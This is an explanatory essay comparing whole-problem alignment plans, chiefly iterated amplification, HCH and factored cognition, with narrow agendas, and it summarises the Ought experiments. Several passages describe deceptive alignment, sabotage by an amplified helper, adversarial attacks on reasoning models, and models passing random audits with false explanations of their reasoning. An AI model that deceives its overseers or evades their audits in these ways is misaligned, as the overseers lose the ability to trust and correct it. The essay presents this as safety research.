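# Whole-problem approaches to AI alignment, such as iterated amplification, compared with narrow technical agendas

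## What makes an alignment approach a whole-problem approach?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act on the intentions of the people who build and use them. Most alignment researchers work on one part of this problem, such as reading what a model represents internally or testing it for misbehaviour. A few have tried to develop a whole-problem approach, which is a research programme that proposes every step from present training methods to AI systems that are far more capable than people and still safe to use, even if some steps remain unsolved. A narrow agenda addresses one part of the problem, and its proponents don't claim that solving that part would be enough. The best-known whole-problem approach is iterated amplification, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano. In this approach, AI helpers strengthen a human overseer, a new model learns from the strengthened overseer,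 and the cycle repeats.

Christiano defines "alignment" narrowly, calling an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motive but not competence. In his analogy, a human assistant who does their best for an employer may still misread an instruction, or buy apples when the employer would have preferred oranges. Christiano counts such a mistake as a gap in knowledge, not a failure of alignment. He admits that the definition is imprecise, since nobody has a good account of what it means for a neural network to "try" to do something, or of what exactly a person "wants". Other researchers use the word more broadly to include helping people work out what they value.

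### Training, and the work people cannot judge

The difficulty begins with how developers make these systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written $\theta$. The developer chooses a loss function $L(\theta)$, which measures how badly the network does on training examples, and gradient descent lowers that loss in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

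Here $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. After enough steps the network scores well, but nobody has written down the procedure it uses. With many different settings of $\theta$, the network can score equally well on the training examples but behave differently on other inputs.

For predicting the next word of a text, the loss is easy to write. For giving a helpful and honest answer it isn't, and reinforcement learning from human feedback gets round this by learning the objective from people's judgments. Raters see two answers, $a$ and $b$, and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model $r$, learns to predict their picks, typically on the assumption that

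$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original network by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training a model on human ratings works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano uses city planning as an example of where this fails. Raters can train a model to produce plans that sound good to them, but someone would have to spend billions trying the plans out to learn which are better than anything a human planner could devise. Or suppose a model proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it along with every good idea of the same kind. If they train the model on their own impressions anyway, a convincing error earns as much reward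 as a correct answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that an unaided human cannot judge reliably, and several of the best-known whole-problem approaches are built around such a method.

### Four questions for a complete plan

A complete plan needs more than better oversight. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the proposals on four points that Hubinger thought any plan for building such AI with current machine learning would have to cover. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment.

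Outer alignment is about whether people would be happy with a model that really was trying to optimise the loss or reward it was trained on. A reward for sounding right, for example, fails this test.

Inner alignment requires the trained model to pursue the intended objective. Good training scores don't guarantee this, because many settings of $\theta$ score equally well and some may pursue a different goal. The most difficult case is deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well on the training objective as a means to a different goal, so its scores are not evidence that it has the intended one. Hubinger argued that earlier writing on amplification and competing proposals had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. He therefore included a component for both in each of the 11 proposals he described, and warned that these were his own versions, which the original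 proponents might not endorse.

Earlier writers treated the remaining two points as one, "competitiveness". A plan has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A plan can do well on one and badly on the other. Hubinger's example of "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, might help to cure major illnesses, but it could not help to align its successor, because its safety depends on never modelling human beings. Competitiveness belongs in the list because building nothing is trivially safe but does not help if other developers go ahead.

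A proposal is a whole-problem approach if it gives some answer, even a conjecture, on each of these four points.

Christiano had set a stricter standard in 2017, when he wrote that he was most interested in solutions that are secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary. He thought that this took argument and analysis, because a method that has worked so far may still break on the inputs that matter. He did not require a system that never errs, only one that never reacts to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful, and that probably rules out any reward function that engineers write by hand. His version of "competitive" is close to a mathematical condition. Let $C(n)$ be the cost of the best unaligned system at capability level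 $n$, and $A(n)$ the extra cost of aligning it. He wanted

$$\frac{A(n)}{C(n) + A(n)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows.}$$

A method that permanently made AI systems 20% more expensive could pass Hubinger's test for a developer with a comfortable lead, but it would fail Christiano's. Christiano gave two reasons for being so strict. The first is that if a method is uncompetitive, it is very hard to estimate in advance by how much. The second is that companies and countries would have to coordinate on using an uncompetitive method, since otherwise the most capable systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk.

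Christiano accepted that nobody may be able to meet these demands, in which case he wanted researchers to find out exactly why. But impossibility is hard to establish. Researchers could spend years failing to make a system provably robust without finding a fundamental obstacle, and meanwhile neglect methods that would have been good enough in practice. It therefore seems best to use Hubinger's four points to decide whether a plan is complete, and Christiano's demands to judge how good its answers are.

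### The test on two cases

A tool that reads one concept from a model's internals belongs to a narrow agenda, though possibly an excellent one. A common example is the linear probe. Researchers record the network's internal activations, a list of numbers $h$, while it processes many true and false statements. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ gives the probability that a statement is false, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for the raters' preferences. Even a probe that works very well has no bearing on outer alignment, because it comes with no training objective. It does bear on inner alignment, since a developer could use it to check whether a model represents its own answer as false. But someone still has to decide when to run the check and what to do after a bad reading, and to find out whether further training would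 push the concept into a form that the probe misses. The probe takes little compute to run, but its competitiveness as a whole approach can't be assessed because it doesn't include a way of building advanced AI whose cost or usefulness could be measured.

Much current research deliberately takes this form. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) treats it as a central challenge to identify concrete technical work that people can do today to prevent catastrophes from future AI. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it is different from planning how to solve the whole alignment problem.

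The same sort of tool can be part of a complete plan. In what Hubinger calls microscope AI, developers train a model purely to predict data, then use transparency tools (his term for methods of inspecting a network's internals) to verify that it is not running any optimisation of its own. They also use the tools to extract what the model has learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. The plan addresses inner alignment by allowing no internal optimiser at all, though Hubinger doubts that anyone can cleanly separate modelling from optimising. On performance, better-informed humans may be enough if the main use of advanced AI is a small number of important decisions, but they will not be enough if customers want systems that act by themselves. On training, Hubinger could point to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as evidence that developers can build strong predictors. Developers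 have since built far stronger ones, so the main remaining question about training is his other doubt, about the cost of extracting what the models have learned.

Hubinger's "imitative amplification + intermittent oversight" is a proposal that specifies the training signal, the checks and the path to stronger models. The model is trained to imitate the answers of a person who has the current model's help. Each time the target of imitation changes, the assisted person checks the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and deliberate attacks. The proposal aims to produce stronger models by repeating this process.

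All four points now have an answer, and Hubinger explains how each could be wrong. Outer alignment depends on whether an enormous tree of people consulting one another would behave well. Inner alignment depends on whether the overseer notices deception before the model becomes good at hiding it, and Hubinger notes that even an overseer stronger than the model might not notice in time. Training could be too expensive if models learn poorly by imitation or rarely pass the check. The trained model could fall short if hard problems require flashes of insight that people can't reproduce by breaking a task into parts.

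Completeness describes a plan's scope and is no evidence that the plan works. Hubinger does not claim to have shown that any of the 11 proposals would work. He thinks microscope AI and STEM AI would likely fail on outer alignment in the limit of perfect training, but hopes that checks on the model would prevent the problem in practice. Both still count as whole-problem approaches. A narrow tool that works, such as a probe, may well do more for safety than a complete plan in which one step is wrong.

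### What "whole" leaves out

Even a successful whole-problem approach would leave many problems unsolved. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, written by Alex Zhu and endorsed by Christiano as a reasonable representation of his views, describes the aim as AI assistants of any level of power that can compete with unaligned systems and that only try to help their operators. The plan does not promise assistants that can prevent nuclear war or dictatorship, make centuries of progress in philosophy, or settle which values an AI system should ultimately serve, though people could use the assistants to pursue those goals. Zhu compares them to a team of 1,000 competent people working for ten years, which could make real progress on preventing nuclear war but is slow and expensive to assemble.

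Zhu imagines two countries in an AI arms race. In the better version, their AI assistants help them negotiate a treaty, and the deeper problems of AI safety get solved during the peace. In the worse version, the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government. He counts even the worse version as a partial success for the technical plan, because humans remain in control.

Researchers disagree about whether a plan may leave so much out. AI systems could put people in situations so unfamiliar, or give them power so quickly, that their moral judgment fails to keep up. A sincere assistant could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Defenders of the narrow definition reply that a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. But a system needs a fair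 idea of what people value to know which actions are drastic. Anyone who finds the worry about people's moral judgment as urgent as the worry about AI motives will think a plan that is complete in Christiano's sense covers perhaps half of the problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the boundary in another place. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two goals. One is safety, by which he means only that humans do not lose control to AI systems seeking power in ways that nobody intended. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. Failing on alignment means failing on safety, and there are several ways not to fail:

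- People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They might still get similar benefits by other means, such as narrower systems or enhanced human cognition.
- They handle it if they build such agents and stay safe but cannot safely draw on the agents' main abilities, for instance because they dare use them only for mathematics.
- They solve it if they build the agents, stay safe, get access to the benefits, and can safely draw on those abilities.

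Hubinger compares only plans for building advanced AI by machine learning, so his comparison doesn't cover a global agreement not to build it. Carlsmith counts such an agreement as a way of avoiding the problem and thinks it should remain an option.

Unlike Christiano's "alignment", Carlsmith's "solving" also doesn't require the system to have particular motives. A superintelligence that did excellent work only because its surroundings left it no better option could count as a solution for Carlsmith, but it would not be aligned in Christiano's sense.

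Carlsmith also leaves out several stricter standards. In his account, solving the problem does not require AI systems that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. Nor does it guarantee safety forever, or even for the next few decades, because one careful developer might succeed when a rogue system is already loose elsewhere. It also does not require methods that stay safe up to the most powerful AI physically possible. Carlsmith argues that the first safe superintelligent systems could help work out how to go further, and that if they tried their hardest and failed, people working alone would not have done better. Christiano had a more demanding target for iterated amplification, since he wanted methods that keep working however powerful the learning becomes.

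## How is iterated amplification supposed to work?

Iterated amplification starts from a trade-off between safety and ability. A developer can train a model to copy a human expert, which keeps its behaviour familiar but limits its ability to roughly the expert's. Or the developer can reward the model for the eventual results of its actions. This can find strategies no human would think of, but the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and the strategy that maximises it may be terrible by their real standards. Christiano proposed staying near the safe end of this trade-off while repeatedly improving the expert that the model learns from.

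### The procedure

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the formal statement of iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. This training strategy builds up a training signal for difficult problems from solutions to easier ones. Let $H$ be a human and $M_0$ a first, weak model.

1. Train $M_0$ on $H$'s own answers or ratings.
2. Form $\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)$. In this step $H$ receives a question, splits it up, sends the parts to copies of $M_n$, and puts an answer together from the replies.
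3. Train a new model, $M_{n+1}$, either to imitate the answers of $\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)$ or to earn high ratings from it.
4. Return to step 2 with $M_{n+1}$ in place of $M_n$.

In one line,

$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)).$$

The first model can help $H$ without knowing anything that $H$ doesn't, because it is fast and $H$ can use many copies at once, much as a chief executive gets more done with a large staff. The amplified system is slow. Christiano imagined a model that answers in a second and a person who consults it thousands of times while spending an hour or a day on one question.

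*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example. A person has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, a question the model can't answer directly. The person asks the model how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). From these answers, the person can reply that sugar is about six times more soluble. The next model learns to give that reply directly.

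OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, describes the same loop as a progression of tasks. Once models can do the small tasks, people break slightly larger ones into pieces that the models can handle. New models are trained on the solutions to do the larger tasks without human help. If everything works, the final system is fully automated.

In practice, developers might train one model continuously, with copies of it helping to supervise, instead of training a series of separate models. Christiano thought this would be more efficient, but it adds a danger because the model could influence the ratings in a way that rewards further influence. To address this, he suggested having $H$ sometimes work without the model, or using an older copy of it as the helper.

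### One question, worked through

Salt and sugar need only one layer of subquestions. Suppose instead that a city council wants to know whether to build a tram along the river road or run more buses there. First imagine the process with no trained models at all, so that $H$ sends each subquestion to another person, who may split it again. With invented figures, it might go like this:

- **What would each option cost per year?** One person finds the length of the route, 8 kilometres, and another finds what similar lines cost, €30 million a kilometre. That makes €240 million, or €8 million a year over 30 years, and running the trams adds €5 million. A third person works out that the extra buses and their drivers would cost €6.7 million a year.
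- **How many trips would people make?** One person counts the residents within ten minutes' walk of the route, and another looks up how many people switched from cars in similar cities. Their answers lead to estimates of 12,000 trips a day by tram and 7,000 by bus.
- **What else would change along the road?** Others report on noise, parking and two years of building work.

$H$ can now tell the council that a trip would cost about €3.00 by tram and €2.60 by bus, and that each extra trip the tram attracts would cost about €3.50. The choice depends on whether the extra trips justify both that cost and the building work. $H$ has not studied any construction contracts, and the person who measured the route did not need to know what the measurement was for.

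Answering a question this way takes too many people. If everyone splits a question into $b$ parts and the tree has $d$ layers below the top, the bottom layer needs $b^d$ people. With $b = 10$ and $d = 6$, one answer takes a million people in the bottom layer and 1,111,111 in the whole tree.

Distillation makes this affordable. $M_0$ imitates one person working alone, so $H$ with ten copies of $M_0$ does roughly what a one-layer tree would do. $M_1$ learns to produce that result in a single call. $H$ with ten copies of $M_1$ then does roughly what a two-layer tree would do, and so on. Each training example costs one human session and $b$ model calls, however deep the tree that it stands for. If developers collect $N$ examples per round, the cost of supervision over $d$ rounds is about

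$$N d \,(c_H + b\,c_M),$$

where $c_H$ is the cost of a human session and $c_M$ the cost of a model call. This grows in proportion to $d$, not exponentially. With 10,000 examples per round, six rounds take 60,000 human sessions, far fewer than the full tree needs for one answer. Afterwards the finished model answers each new question in one call. The saving is real only if the model generalises well from its examples and if small errors of imitation don't build up from round to round.

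Christiano also tried to estimate the extra cost of training when the overseer rates the model's work. He multiplied the share of attempts that the overseer rates by how many times more the overseer costs than the model, then added the slowdown from safety training. In 2017 he gave $10\% + 0.01\% \times 1000 = 20\%$ as an example he would be happy with, though his long-term target for competitiveness was stricter. Training a series of models adds to the total, but if each model takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier models together add only 25% to the training time of the last.

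### HCH, the idealised limit

If the tree of people has no limit on its depth, the result is what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine:

$$\text{HCH}(q) = H\text{'s answer to } q \text{ when } H \text{ can put questions to HCH}.$$

No computer could run this process, but the definition is short and precise. In 2016 Christiano thought it was the best available way to specify what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone can give, though he said it had plenty of problems. In *Capability amplification* he argues that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH.

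HCH therefore also shows where the method might fail. Christiano asks whether people who each work for one day, and who have never seen calculus, could together write a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them has time to learn the subject, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still write correct sentences about it. If no arrangement of such people can do this, amplification based on them can't either. Christiano called this a hard problem, and the non-profit Ought later set out to gather evidence on how well people can divide difficult work.

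### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

A similar loop had already produced a superhuman player of the board game Go. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) explains how DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned a function $p$ that predicts which move the program will finally choose and a function $v$ that predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game and uses $p$ and $v$ to decide where to look. Training then adjusts $p$ to predict the outcome of the search without running it. As $p$ improves, the search gets stronger and gives $p$ a better target to learn from.

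Here the tree search is the amplification step and the training of $p$ is the distillation step. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program gets some correction from outside even when both sides play badly. The council's question about trams has no such outside check. According to OpenAI, a related difference is that expert iteration, the general method behind AlphaGo Zero, reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build one.

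The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is also weaker on safety than on ability. Christiano noted that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a roughly aligned system think for longer would preserve it. Zhu warns in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that people often mistake the AlphaGo Zero loop for the whole plan. The loop explains how the models gain ability but omits the parts that are supposed to keep them aligned, such as inspecting their reasoning and making them robust to unusual inputs.

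### The induction argument

The argument for safety has the form of a mathematical induction:

- The starting human and the first model are aligned.
- If $M_n$ is aligned, then $\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)$ is aligned.
- If $\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)$ is aligned, then $M_{n+1}$ is aligned.

If all three statements hold, every model in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes. In 2017 Christiano called the argument plausible, but said that nobody had formalised it and that it might be impossible to formalise completely. A system may also be aligned only with high probability, and the chance of failure could grow exponentially over the rounds. He still gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing safe, state-of-the-art systems that learn by trial and error without explicit planning.

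A group of aligned workers is not necessarily aligned as a whole. In a 2018 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that aligned workers who each understand only a fragment of a computation can't tell whether the whole serves a good purpose. Christiano's plan therefore has to do more than make each worker aligned.

### Keeping the amplified system reliable and secure

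Christiano divides amplification into three problems. Capability amplification makes a system better at its tasks, as in the examples above, but done naively it also makes failures more common. If an answer depends on ten calls to a model, and each call goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer will be wrong almost 10% of the time. With a hundred calls, it will be wrong 63% of the time. Christiano worried most about a copy that stops trying to help, because its contribution can corrupt everything built on it.

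Reliability amplification combines several fallible copies into a more dependable group. Zhu's example is a set of agents that each answer correctly 80% of the time. If five of them answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority decides, the group is right with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. The majority's chance of choosing correctly rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 (*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, 2026), provided each voter does better than chance and, in the theorem's classical form, errs independently of the others.

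Copies of one model are unlikely to satisfy the second condition. If all five copies fail on the same 20% of questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the four extra calls add nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy, even when the votes are independent. If each copy has only a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of five has about a 32% chance.

Christiano's scheme doesn't use a simple vote, since many tasks have no single right answer. Instead, three copies discuss the task, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. If each copy goes bad with probability $\varepsilon$, and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the chance of failure falls to about $3\varepsilon^2$, so 1% becomes 0.03%. But the good copies must recognise each other's good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't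 tell which is which, voting does not help. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also steer the discussion.

Security amplification deals with inputs that make every copy fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades him to sabotage the group he is working with. If the group were ten copies of him and all of them read the argument, all ten would become saboteurs. He proposes dividing the input so finely that no copy reads anything complex enough to contain an attack. If the simplest attack on one person is more complex than any question that is too simple to split further, and every other question splits into strictly simpler ones, an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one of its members. By repeating the process with groups made of groups, developers might make even the simplest attack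 too complex for anyone to find.

The measure of complexity is still rough. Christiano defined it as $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is roughly the chance that a person choosing questions at random would choose $Q$, and he was sure someone would find a better definition. He felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. Ten testers could try about two million questions a year, and he expected deliberate search to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times faster than random sampling.

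Splitting the input also makes a group less capable. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence without being able to explain each step, so a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate it worse. Christiano was willing to accept such losses if the group could get the knowledge it needed in other ways. He later concluded that meta-execution, his specific method for dividing inputs, could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

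There is some evidence on a simpler form of amplification, in which one model thinks for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computing the models used to answer. More computing made the models harder to attack, even though the researchers had not trained them against those attacks. In many cases the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions. This gives some support to the idea that extra thought can remove weaknesses that nobody has identified. It is weaker evidence for security amplification as Christiano described it, because the models did not divide the inputs among copies, and a secure method has to work in the exceptional cases too.

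### Training the next model

The distillation step has its own safeguards, beginning with the training target. Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly the overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. In Zhu's simplified version, the overseer rates each action from 1 to 5 on seeing it. The model needs only a crude picture of what people value to predict that they would give a very low rating to an attempt to deceive or kill them. Rating actions one at a time also helps, because a search over whole sequences of actions would have more room to find one that wins approval by misleading the overseer.

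The overseer's ratings must reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a model assigns a 1% chance to a bridge collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the model drives across. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, because it takes only a little longer, the model takes the detour.

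An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Because an unaided human overseer would hold a superhuman model back, the amplified system does the rating. Zhu says that imitation mainly gets the new model started, and that most of the assurance about alignment comes from reinforcement learning under the amplified overseer, on a wide range of tasks. (Recursive reward modelling, a close relative, also uses AI assistants to help people evaluate a model's work.)

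The overseer has to remain more capable than the model it trains. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back, because $M_{n+1}$ should be stronger than $M_n$ but much weaker than $\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)$. If so, the overseer can examine the new model's plans in detail and recognise a harmful one. Doing this for every action takes too much work, so the overseer conducts deep audits at random. During an audit, the model must explain why it acted as it did, in as much detail as the overseer wants, and it receives a severe penalty if the explanation reveals an attempt at subversion.

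Tax inspectors rely on the same logic. Let $q$ be the chance of an audit, $s$ the chance that an audit detects subversion, $g$ the reward that undetected subversion would bring, and $P$ the penalty. Subversion has a negative expected reward when

$$q s P > (1 - q s)\, g.$$

If the overseer audits 1% of actions and catches 90% of the subversion it examines, the penalty must be about 110 times the gain. If it catches only 9%, the penalty must be about 1,100 times the gain, and if it catches none, no penalty is large enough. A strong overseer doesn't help if the model can give a false explanation that passes its checks. Zhu expected honesty to be the easiest way for a model to pass thorough audits, but acknowledged that nothing guarantees this. Zhu also listed getting models to explain their own reasoning as a major open problem in Christiano's agenda.

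## Can hard questions be split into parts that people can check?

Iterated amplification depends on being able to divide work. Copies of a model make a person a stronger overseer only if the copies can take over parts of the problem, and an overseer auditing a plan too complex for one person has to examine it piece by piece. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split this way, into small tasks for workers who each see only part of the problem.

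Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea by considering which questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. In that time, a person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but someone who has never heard of supersymmetry can't learn what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks spontaneously. If hard questions can be split into small enough parts, many such people could answer this one together, though none of them would know the big picture.

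The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that a group of limited workers can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. The second is that people can judge each part separately, and that an answer whose parts all pass is probably right. A company that only wants a more capable product needs only the first to be true. Iterated amplification needs both, because a group of models could become very capable by dividing up work that no person can follow.

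### What models learn when the split is easy

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five puzzles with exact answers. In one, the model sees a permutation $\sigma$, a rule that shuffles 64 items, and has to say where item $x$ ends up after $k$ shuffles. The overseer can look up the result of a single shuffle. Longer questions split in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

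To find the result of 32 shuffles, the overseer asks one copy of the model for the result of the first 16, then asks another copy to apply 16 more to that result. The other puzzles involve following chains of definitions, adding up a function's values, and finding paths and labels in networks.

A hand-written program split the questions, with no people involved, and a second network learned to imitate it so that the researchers could query the program less often. Each puzzle took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program. The model trained by amplification learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, which needed tens of millions of those answers. Amplification took about twice as much computing per question.

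On the permutation puzzle, accuracy fell slightly with each extra layer, but the model still learned. One worry about the loop had been that small errors would build up from round to round until training failed, and that did not happen here. The experiment could not test whether people can divide real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

They also pointed out that the trained model does not keep the problem split into parts and may solve the puzzle in a completely different way. They saw this as an advantage because working on a problem as a whole is often much more efficient. But it makes checking harder, because an overseer can inspect the parts during training, while the finished model gives its answer without them.

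OpenAI researchers then tried a task with real text and real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, which they could do quickly without reading the whole book. The model's summaries were generally sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written ones. Another model using these summaries got competitive results on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts.

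This is good evidence that splitting a task can save supervision. But nobody had to work out how to split this one, because a book's text already comes in order. The method can also lose details without any rater noticing. Suppose a detective novel mentions muddy boots in chapter 2 and explains them in chapter 30. Whoever summarises chapter 2 has no reason to include the boots, and a rater who compares the final summary with the summaries it was made from can't see that they are missing.

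Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it up to summarise it. Splitting it still helps a person check a summary without reading the book.

### People working in pieces

Ought started with human workers because the language models of 2018 could not reason about open-ended questions. It ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and spent 90 seconds on each piece of work. Ought (2018) found that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours when split up this way, so the groups finished only a few.

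Ought's researchers were still confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. They tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected they had not yet reached the hardest part of it.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that Ought ran in the same autumn. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a computer program. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for a new player. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

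In Goldhaber and Evans's relay experiment, 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Even at 90 minutes per problem, one capable person could solve 32 in that time. This comparison is unfair to the relay because players spread their time thinly across the problems and most chains of players stopped early. Some volunteers could not have solved the problems alone either, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work.

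The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One player described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that did not require understanding the full problem. Dividing the problem into such jobs worked well, but the players had trouble finding a way to do it.

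The relay was also an easier test than a tree of subquestions in one respect, since every player could read the original problem.

### Checking in pieces

In 2019 Ought switched its experiments from having people produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. If experts or models can already produce good answers as a whole, researchers don't need to recreate their thinking step by step. Checking an answer may also be easier than producing one, as it is with a Sudoku. And a method for telling better answers from worse ones can be used directly as a training signal.

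Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the design. A judge has to decide what a critic thought of an album, but can read only part of the review, at most 650 characters. Two experts, who stand in for AI systems that know more than their overseer, have read all of it. One is honest, and the other tries to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge can ask up to six questions. Each question goes to a new judge, who chooses between the two experts' replies in the same way. The experts can lie about anything except what the text says and where it says it.

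After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees of questions also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which makes the method similar to debate.

Ought also tried to automate the splitting with GPT-2. Its system answered about 30% of a set of compound factual questions by breaking them up and searching the web. On estimation problems, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Models today can suggest reasonable subquestions for almost anything, so the remaining questions are whether a given split is good and whether people can check the parts.

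A simpler experiment by Ought (2020) provides the clearest numbers. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the case and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 cases, 25 of them for false claims, and 2,722 judgments.

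| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The judges did better with evidence than without it, but the table makes the method look better than it should. Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and other reasonable cut-offs reduced the accuracy in the last row to between 55% and 67%. With so few cases, the standard error on 69% is about seven percentage points, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Ought agreed that it had not shown any benefit from the extra layer. This matters because factored cognition predicts that deeper trees will do better.

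Requiring every step to pass also lets errors compound over the steps of a case, just as they do over a series of model calls. The deepest cases had 4.2 steps on average, so if judges accepted each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 39% of true claims would pass. Smaller steps help only if they make each judgment much more reliable. EleutherAI found the same problem in an early test of a language model on nested arithmetic, where mistakes increased with depth. Newer models can do such sums easily, but long arguments about messier subjects are still vulnerable to compounding errors.

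Ought also studied the failures. At one setting of the cut-offs, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations from a review called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review suggested that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the opposing expert could quote only 200.

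True claims failed for similar reasons. A critic can spend a paragraph describing a film's scenes and make it obvious that the film is good without ever stating it. Ought expected larger trees to help and proposed letting experts explain their objections in their own words, but it had not yet tried either.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the disappointing results were predictable from the way companies work. He calls HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting one another, an infinite bureaucracy. Most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still perform badly. That is a reason to doubt the hope of HCH's supporters that it will avoid the usual failings of bureaucracies because everyone in it is trying to help.

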